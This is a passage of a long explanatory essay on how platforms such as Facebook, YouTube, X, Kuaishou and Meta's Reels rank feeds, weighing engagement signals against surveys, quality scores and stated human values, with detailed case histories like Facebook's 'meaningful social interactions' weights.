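Participants chose for an imaginary user, which was meant to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers but may have encouraged them to describe the feed people ought to want. Any survey has some version of this problem. People can also lack the knowledge to act on their own values. Two participants wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement algorithm would. Another participant expected users' political preferences to change from one day to the next.

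According to *Ranking by engagement*, platforms have found that users often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time, and that users' answers to most questions of this kind closely follow what they already engage with. Users are also fairly positive about content that companies consider offensive or harmful.

The wording of survey questions adds another problem. Cunningham describes platforms that try several versions of a question and keep the one whose answers best match the company's own measures of quality and sensitivity. This is how they arrive at awkward questions such as whether a post is good for the world. The company can then present its own judgment as the users' preference. Clicks and survey answers are evidence of what a person values, but neither settles it, and a system designer has to ask how the conditions under which they were collected affected them.

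### The case for trusting behavior

Defenders of revealed preference can point to Facebook's News Feed. When it appeared in 2006, users demanded its removal, but Facebook kept it and added privacy controls. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology business, that the company recognized that users liked the feed despite what they said, and that the next 15 years proved it right. People are often bad at predicting what they will enjoy, especially if it is new, and complaining is much easier than leaving.

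Retention strengthens the argument, because impulse doesn't explain well why someone repeats a choice for years. According to Cunningham, in long experiments engagement-ranked feeds typically produce 1% to 9% more daily active users than chronological ones. These users know the product and could stop opening it. Many engineers add that a company would be paternalistic to override those choices with its own idea of quality.

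This defense is partly right in the two-selves model, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But a user comes back as long as the benefit is not negative. In the table, the user whose content is harder to stop opens the app every time and gains nothing, although the same platform could have provided a benefit of 2. Retention therefore shows that a service is at least tolerable compared with the alternatives, which may be poor if all of a user's friends use the same app. Facebook's users in 2006 could not choose Facebook without News Feed, so staying did not show that they preferred to have it.

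The charge of paternalism also applies to engagement ranking. A company that counts a reply more heavily than a like has decided which behavior represents the user, even though users also mute accounts, set time limits and delete apps. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for signs like these. If more users add break reminders as engagement rises, or if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop using rather than better.

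They also suggest using small surveys to find where engagement and satisfaction rise together, so that a platform can rely on its plentiful behavioral data there and be more careful elsewhere. Politics clearly calls for care, given what Twitter's users said about their political tweets. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed, and two other platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that they also rank political and health content differently.

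## Which human values have platforms tried to build into ranking?

Facebook's special treatment of political posts is one of many ranking changes that companies have made in the name of some value. Stray and colleagues examined several of these changes in a 2021 paper and found a common procedure, which they call values engineering. A company turns a value into labeled data, trains a classifier on the data and uses the classifier to adjust the ranking.

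### From a value to a ranking change

The procedure has three steps, and designers applied all of them to clickbait. The first step is to identify the problem. Designers of systems that ranked by predicted clicks noticed that users were opening misleadingly presented videos and soon leaving, and they worked out a definition of clickbait.

In the second step, operationalization, the company needs a procedure for deciding whether an item is clickbait. The first procedures were simple formulas. Yahoo and Facebook measured dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the list. Facebook also compared an article's clicks with its shares, presumably because people seldom share something that disappointed them. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples that people had labeled as clickbait. These worked better than the formulas, which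 Stray and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible model. Some values don't need a classifier. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* gives the example of timeliness, for which a designer can simply treat posts from the last day or week as the most timely and gradually give older ones less weight.

The third step, adjustment, can happen at three points. During training, engineers can add reducing clickbait to the model's objectives. Before a launch, they can track how common clickbait is and favor changes that reduce it. When a user opens the feed, the system can lower the scores of suspected clickbait or remove it, sometimes after a person has reviewed it.

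Inside a large company, the third step also involves negotiation. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues describe a hypothetical news service that wants to show more political diversity. The team first checks that opposing views do not make readers more hostile. It then asks raters whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model on their answers. Diversity is a property of a list, so the system has to score whole lists instead of single articles, which takes more computation. If a test shows more diversity but less engagement, the teams have to agree on whether the gain is worth the loss. After the launch, the team makes diversity a guardrail so that another team does not undo the improvement without noticing. Stray and colleagues drew the case from their own experience because companies publish little about this work.

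### Five themes and what companies have built

The synthesis discusses its list of values under five themes. The table sets them beside some of the things companies have built.

| Theme | Some of its values | What companies have built |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness, control, agency | YouTube's watch time, Pinterest's survey on relevance |
| Well-being | Connection, belonging, mental health | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" |
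| Legal and human rights | Privacy, transparency, fairness | Spotify's exposure for lesser-known artists, X's published code |
| Public discourse | Accuracy, diversity, informativeness | Facebook's use of fact-checkers, coverage targets at news publishers |
| Safety | Freedom from bullying, attacks and disturbing content | Toxicity classifiers, part of Twitter's conversation metrics |

Companies have done the most with values that a rater can judge one item at a time, for example by reading a comment and deciding whether it is toxic. Nobody can tell from a post whether it will leave its readers happier in six months, and the synthesis calls long-term well-being a major open problem. Other values on the list, such as environmental sustainability and civic engagement, hardly came up as concerns for online platforms in the literature or in the survey of experts.

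Even single items are hard to judge. Toxicity classifiers can misinterpret what people mean in ways that depend on race and gender. Checking a video may require finding and talking to a witness, so Facebook's models mostly detected near-copies of posts that fact-checkers had already debunked, or unreliable sites and accounts. Free expression also conflicts with safety, since some users will feel threatened if others can say anything they want.

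### Watch time, healthy conversation and unknown artists

YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks toward watch time raised retention. In Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a writer who had worked at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls that the switch also led to videos made longer for the sake of length, and to clicks on racy thumbnails. The longer videos correspond to the padded content in the two-selves model, which doubles the time spent and halves the user's benefit. Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) reports that YouTube added measures of user satisfaction from around 2015. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* also mentions "social responsibility" metrics from about the same time.

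The same former employee writes that optimizing for favorites and replies at Twitter brought toxic posts to the top of the feed. In 2018 the company set out to measure "healthy conversation" instead. One version had four parts: shared attention (people discuss the same subjects), shared reality (they start from the same facts), variety (they meet different opinions) and receptivity (they listen to those opinions). Twitter also tested a toxicity model from Jigsaw, a Google unit, as part of the effort. By the time of the 2021 paper, the four-part version had become a prototype trained on human labels.

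Spotify has tried to make its playlists fair to the artists who supply its content. Listening tends to concentrate on a few stars, and artists whom nobody hears have little reason to stay on the platform. The company therefore defined a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. This definition is easy to compute and serves Spotify's interest in keeping artists, which may explain why it is more specific than most attempts at fairness.

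News publishers can define diversity in several ways. FD Mediagroep, a Dutch publisher, changed its recommender to promote fresh articles and to raise coverage, the share of its articles that the system recommends to at least one reader. Even with high coverage, every reader could still see only one side of a debate. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story's importance, public service value and lifespan, and uses those ratings in its ranking. The problem that diversity targets address may be smaller than many people assume. The synthesis cites research in which personalized news was no less diverse than the news human editors selected.

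Pinterest asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Pinterest uses the answers to judge new models before launch and to diagnose problems with existing ones.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The largest and best-documented attempt to build a value into ranking began in January 2018. Adam Mosseri (2018), then the head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that Facebook would make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

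Much of what happened next is known from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's records. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. More interaction between friends seemed likely to help with both problems, so Facebook made it the new goal, under the name "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

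The team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how it chose these weights. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments to predict how many new posts the people who had posted them would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is a form of engagement and differs from what they found meaningful.

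| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an event RSVP.) Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as many as a like at full value. Facebook measured its success by these points and arranged the News Feed to produce as many of them as possible.

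#### Effects on use and satisfaction

By the company's usual measures, the change worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In India, however, it reduced the number of daily users on Android phones. Accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. By September 2018 Facebook had chosen 11 countries where it would put more video back into the feed, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

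The evidence on users' well-being is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. Other large surveys asked about satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed the people who mattered to the user, and found differences that were at most barely significant. Facebook had published none of this by the time of the 2021 alignment paper, which could say only that the effects might be large.

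One internal memo did report a benefit: posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. Unlike the holdout test, those surveys do not isolate the effect of the ranking.

#### Evidence that outrage gained

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

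In November 2018, Facebook's own researchers found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, because a provocative story could attract both. Other data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which Facebook's new ranking formula weighted heavily.

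Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that they had changed what they posted because of its new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them, but the incentive they describe follows directly from the ranking's point system.

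If the parties were right, the holdout tests missed part of the effect. A party that writes angrier posts writes them for everybody, including the holdout group, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change. The survey of 100,000 people shows that the new ranking did little for individual users' well-being over six months, given the same supply of posts, but it cannot show how the ranking changed that supply.

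#### The corrections

Facebook took the longest to fix the weight it gave the angry emoji. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, although a staff member had asked whether this would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

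Facebook first cut the weight of the angry emoji in 2018, from five likes to four, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, but an internal note that Metz quotes suggests that all reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that managers abandoned a proposal for larger cuts at the last moment in 2019 and reduced the weight to 1.5 in 2020. That autumn, Facebook planned to set it to zero. The team had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. After the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before, so Facebook could apparently have made the change years earlier without hurting itself.

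Reshares were a harder case because Facebook expected a tradeoff. The formula raised a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or reshare it. In tests, weakening this term reduced the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook weakened it for political and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but Stepanov reported to colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was prepared to reject the change to protect MSI, a metric it had introduced as a stand-in for well-being.

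Penalizing individual posts did not always help either. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top anyway. Facebook also planned to exclude bullying and posts that beg for engagement from the MSI metric, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, and in 2020 it decided to exclude deleted comments and single-character comments.

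Two later measures relied less on the points. According to internal documents from 2020, Facebook planned to use answers to its "good for the world" survey to support models for demoting unwelcome content. In 2021, the company stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, explained that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

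### What the platforms aim at in 2026

X says its ranking aims for relevance, judged by a user's past engagement. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company's May code release left out the weights given to predicted user actions, but a larger release on August 13 included them. A predicted link copy counts 40 times as much as a predicted like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, lists more of the roughly 60 predictions, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

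The weights multiply the probability that a viewer will take each action, and few people report posts. If a viewer has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. The weights led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which wrongly assumes that they multiply the number of reports and likes.

Several other rules in the code serve recognizable values. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep at least 25%, which leaves room for other authors. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to about 15th place in the feed, much as Spotify gives exposure to unknown artists. If two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. X is repeating part of Facebook's experiment, since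 the higher weight applies to any predicted reply, friendly or angry. Replies also had almost no correlation with X users' own values in the 2024 data.

In August, X stressed transparency more than any other value. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether the platform is fair, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Some users can now also look up the labels that limit the reach of their posts. However, X has not released the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The company says that spammers would exploit them. Outsiders can therefore see what a label does to a post but cannot check how these systems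 assign it, which is the step where a company defines the value.

Companies have also dropped earlier commitments. In January, Elon Musk promised new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land, but the next large releases came in May and August. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking program and show people more political content again. That reversed much of what Facebook had done for public discourse since Mosseri (2018) promised in *News Feed FYI* to favor news from publications that users rated as trustworthy.

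### Is values engineering still reactive?

The 2021 paper criticized companies for reacting to problems after they have spread, handling them one at a time, and favoring their designers' views. The angry emoji is good evidence for the first criticism, because Facebook took about three years to correct the emoji's ranking weight, which staff had questioned early on.

The history of MSI gives less support to the second criticism. MSI was the kind of change the critics wanted, a single change meant to serve a broad human value, and it barely moved users' answers to questions about their lives. Changing the weight of one emoji had clearer benefits. A company at the 2024 workshop on ranking signals likewise advised, from its own experience, that "a narrow scope works". For example, it is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but very difficult to raise general well-being.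 Working on one problem at a time therefore seems reasonable, provided that somebody notices the right problems.

Employees at Facebook and X have had the final say over which values go into ranking. Facebook asked tens of thousands of people what they found meaningful, but in only five countries, and its staff made the final decisions. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet in late 2019 the formula still counted it like any other reaction. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher, told Metz that people there used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends, so the idea behind "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) fitted them poorly. X now accepts suggested changes to its code, but its engineers decide which to adopt, and few users can read the code. Laws sometimes add a value too. X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the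 statute quoted above it.

The 2021 paper gives less attention to what happens after a company finds a problem. With reshares, Facebook's researchers had identified the harm, measured it and tested a remedy, but the chief executive would not accept the likely loss of engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that many platforms still tie employees' performance reviews to engagement, so a team that gives up some engagement for another value may get worse reviews.

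The technical work has become easier. Stray and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the research, labeling and training for one new concept took months if not years. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected generative AI to label content faster and more cheaply than people, but they left open how to keep humans involved in individual moderation decisions.

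## Can surveys and quality scores improve on engagement?

Facebook's "good for the world" question is an item-level survey, which asks a user about one item. Twitter's toxicity model produces a quality score. Companies have tested what each kind of signal adds to predicted engagement and have published more of the results since 2024.

### From a rare answer to a ranking term

Surveys produce very little data. Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows this question on about 0.5% of video views, and that fewer than 2% of viewers who see it click on it. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view produces a watch time.

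A company usually picks at random which views to ask about. A small share of users produces most likes and comments, and few people use the controls for adjusting a feed, so the company learns more about everyone else from a random sample. The sample is also harder to manipulate, because users cannot choose which post the company asks about. But Kuaishou waits until someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it learns little about videos that people skip at once.

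The company then corrects for differences in response rates. If heavy users answer 4% of the time and light users 1%, each light user's answer should count four times as much as a heavy user's. Companies calculate these weights from age, region, activity and similar data, but they cannot correct for differences the data does not reflect. If irritated people dismiss the survey and nothing else in the data reveals their irritation, the weighted answers will still be too favorable.

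Next, a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for short videos. Meta asks users "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, reduces the answers to two categories, and trains a small model on them. This model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do, so it partly learns which mix of predicted actions goes with a good match. Engineers otherwise decide this by judgment when they set the weights.

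Finally, the prediction becomes a new term in the scoring formula. On Reels, videos with a high predicted survey answer get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier in the recommendation process, to find more candidates that fit a user's interests.

Kuaishou changes the main ranking model instead of adding a term. If the model trained on all its data at once, the behavior data would swamp the survey answers, so Li and colleagues give the answers a separate branch with its own small set of parameters, which training on behavior cannot overwrite. An additional training objective, borrowed from language models, rewards the main model for separating satisfying videos from unsatisfying ones more clearly than the survey branch does. After training, the main model ranks videos without the survey branch.

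### Wording, scales and weak predictions

A survey can resolve ambiguities that clicks and likes leave open. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at the Grammys may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. But survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. Participants in the 2024 workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues had often found that answers differed significantly between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry.

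Answers also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Several participants said it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 out of five. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the question hardly separates a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, ranging from "not good" through three degrees of good to "absolutely outstanding".

A newer YouTube survey question has a judgment built into its wording. In March 2026 the company began asking viewers whether a video feels like "AI slop", on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop in content quality push*. "Slop" is an insult, and a viewer who thinks a video is an excellent use of AI has no way to say so. YouTube has not explained what it will do with the answers. If it averages them for each video, it will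 have a quality score.

Predicting the answers is even harder. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, although some predictions did better. If half of all answers are positive and a model sorts posts into a better half and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of answers are positive in the better half and 40% in the worse half. Such a model is often wrong about a single post, but it can still improve a feed when it helps choose among hundreds of candidates. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may fail for politics unless the company collects more answers about political posts.

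Meta's figures for Reels are somewhat better, though not directly comparable. Its survey model guessed users' interests correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for its older rule. When the survey model identified a video as a good match, users agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% under the older rule.

### What the workshop could document

The workshop included people from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, as well as former employees of an eighth platform. The group spent eight hours debating and revising 20 propositions that the organizers had drafted. Because the discussion was off the record, Cunningham and colleagues listed public evidence separately from what participants said.

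| Proposition | Public evidence in 2024 | Reported only in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scores often raise long-term retention | Long tests at YouTube and Facebook | Participants generally believed this of many types of score |
| Quality and predicted engagement often conflict | Leaked Facebook analyses and outside studies of what people share | The conflict is especially strong for posts with long chains of reshares |
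| Companies can predict survey answers and rank by them | Descriptions by YouTube, Facebook and Instagram | Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys |
| Ranking by survey answers helps retention | Nothing clear | Several platforms had a survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but not all surveys did |

Outsiders can't check the right-hand column or tell which company said what. The participants were also willing to spend a day on the subject, which may be why five of seven used surveys while the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice uncommon across the industry. According to the institute, surveys are uncommon because they take more effort than logging clicks, give noisy answers and annoy users.

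It is hard to tell from a feed how often quality and engagement conflict. A low-quality post usually gets into a ranked feed only if its predicted engagement is very high. Quality and engagement can therefore appear to conflict among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated among posts in general. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds doesn't solve the problem, because the ranked feed already uses quality scores. In the 2020 election experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

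Platforms disagree about whether content that comes close to breaking their rules is more engaging. Zuckerberg wrote that it is on Facebook, but YouTube said in a 2021 blog post that it had no evidence that such videos are more engaging on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get relatively few views. However, YouTube had been demoting these videos since 2019, so their view counts partly reflect its own policy.

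### Short and long tests disagree

The clearest public evidence for quality scores comes from two changes whose effects reversed over time. YouTube began ranking "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group. The 2021 blog post, which probably describes the same change, reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months but doesn't mention the initial drop.

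Facebook ran the opposite experiment by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. The terms for clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to display advertising) made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users with the full set of terms.

An ordinary launch test of one or two weeks would have led both companies to the wrong conclusion. A plausible reason for the reversal is that people need time to learn that a feed disappoints them, but the experiments do not show whether this happened. Facebook's test may also understate the long-term benefit of quality terms, because publishers were still writing for a platform where nearly everyone's feed penalized clickbait.

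Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that it is hard to convince people to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. Their caution is reasonable, because a manager can't tell from two reversals how many other early losses would have turned into gains, and a company that waited two years on every disappointing test would also keep a lot of bad changes. Long holdouts for a few important quality terms would give better guidance than either waiting on every test or rejecting every early loss.

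### Newer tests of survey-based ranking

By 2026, companies had begun to fill the gap in public evidence on surveys. Kuaishou tested its method for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic in two parts of its service. The share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. A seven-day retention measure rose by only about 0.04% in both. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but in Kuaishou's earlier test on a similar share of traffic, an effect of that size was barely distinguishable from zero.

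Meta reports larger changes from a test with over 10 million Reels users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but does not say by how much.

Survey ratings should improve when a company ranks by predicted survey ratings, so other outcomes are a better check. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that corrects for differences in who responds. After one platform launched it, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate of "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Companies are more likely to publish tests that worked, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that the measured effects of winning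 experiments tend to be too high because luck helps decide which experiments win.

### When viewers are satisfied with a false video

YouTube has used surveys and quality scores together for years. It asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings for everyone, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

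According to the 2021 post, however, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. For news and information, human raters therefore judge factors such as the speaker's expertise and reputation, and whether the video is misleading or could cause harm. A model extends their judgments to all videos. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

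Better survey questions cannot replace these scores. A survey of viewers measures what a video does for the person watching it, but a false medical claim can also harm that person's children. Quality scores can reflect effects on other people, but they let the company and its raters decide what counts as quality.

On its help page, YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals and names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals. In September 2026, Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said that surveys help it separate time spent from satisfaction, for example when a viewer waits for a payoff that never comes. The weight of each signal varies by person, device and moment. Beaupré said YouTube judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered, but PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their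 feed, YouTube director says* notes that he gave no data.

### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers from very unlikely to very likely. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries on a large video platform between December 2024 and January 2025, including answers about videos that people had skipped. Other users answered one of two older questions, which asked whether a video was worth their time (76,263 answers) or matched their interests (58,872).

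The new question partly overlaps with the old ones. Its answers had a correlation of 0.63 with those for "worth your time" and 0.58 with those for interest matching, calculated from users' average answers within types of content. The correlation with "worth your time" was higher for videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects (0.69) than for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51).

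The researchers then tried to predict who would watch more than a minimal number of videos the next day. A model with 28 days of history, same-day activity and other data was right 78% of the time. Adding a person's answer to the new question raised this to 83%. For users with little history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the older questions improved the predictions significantly.

This result has two limits. It uses people's actual answers, whereas a ranking system nearly always has to use predicted ones. Also, someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" regardless of the video, so their answer would predict their return without showing that the video contributed to it.

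A live test can address both. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answer from predicted actions, content data and negative feedback, leaving out neutral answers. With p as the predicted probability of a positive answer, the system adjusts the usual score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score unchanged.

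With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.50 does not change, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.10. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be correct. They accepted 60% for demotions, so about four in ten demotions were mistakes.

The table shows the results of a 14-day test.

| Outcome | Change in percent | 95% confidence interval |
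|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Likes | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Other negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

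Sessions rose by about three visits in every 10,000, and the interval almost reaches zero. The drop in complaints is much larger and more certain. Some of that drop probably follows directly from the method, because negative feedback is one of the model's inputs, but users did get fewer videos they objected to.

### Human value or a better form of engagement?

There is a good case that the new question measures something users value. Unlike a click, a survey answer comes after the person has seen the item, and it requires at least a moment of thought. Iyer describes this as the difference between what people want and what they "want to want". Stray added in the same interview that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. In the two-selves model, a question about returning is addressed to the reflective self. The correlation with "worth your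 time" and the fall in complaints fit this view.

The opposing case starts with the researchers' decision to judge each question by how well it predicted next-day use, which is the company's own goal. The "worth your time" question failed by that standard, though it comes closer to asking about value. A person who is trying to quit an app and expects to fail could honestly answer "very likely". In the two-selves model, a user can also keep returning while gaining nothing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore rejects the assumption that engagement, even over the long term, is a suitable proxy for user value.

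The second case is stronger, at least for now. The question asks for a forecast of behavior, and neither the next-day predictions nor the 14-day test included an outcome that could distinguish a welcome habit from an unwelcome one. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results do not establish longer-run value for users. The question is still an improvement on clicks, because a company that ranks by it receives fewer complaints and loses no visits.

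Choosing survey questions by how well they predict return visits may not even help the company. Interest matching added almost nothing to the next-day predictions, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by predicted interest matching raised retention. Perhaps one person's answer about one video does little to predict whether they return the next day, but better matches across a whole feed still bring people back.

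A company could learn more by asking some users a month later, including people who had stopped using the app, whether they were glad they had spent time on it. Hinge, a dating app, already does something similar by asking users how their dates went. The follow-up would need to ask about time spent on the platform, because surveys of general well-being seldom detect any effect of a ranking change. If people who said they would return were later glad they had, there would be more reason to think that the question about returning measures value.

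## Can language models rank posts by values that people state?

A company that wants a new survey signal or quality score usually has to collect thousands of human answers. A large language model can instead rate a post for a value such as caring, using only a written definition and perhaps a few examples. A person or an institution sets a weight for each value, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their ratings.

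Suppose a model rates posts from 0 to 6 on each value. In Post A, someone thanks the neighbors who looked after a sick parent. The post scores 4 for caring and 0 for achievement. In Post B, someone announces a scholarship and briefly thanks a teacher. That post scores 1 for caring and 5 for achievement. A user gives caring a weight of 1 and tries three weights for achievement.

| Weight on achievement | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
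|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| 0.6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | B |

Giving achievement a negative weight would move posts about it down the feed. The scoring formula is the same as an ordinary recommender's, with value ratings in place of predicted clicks and comments. In the simplest version, a post has the same ratings for every viewer, so two people with the same available posts get different feeds only if they set different weights.

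### A political-science scale as a ranking objective

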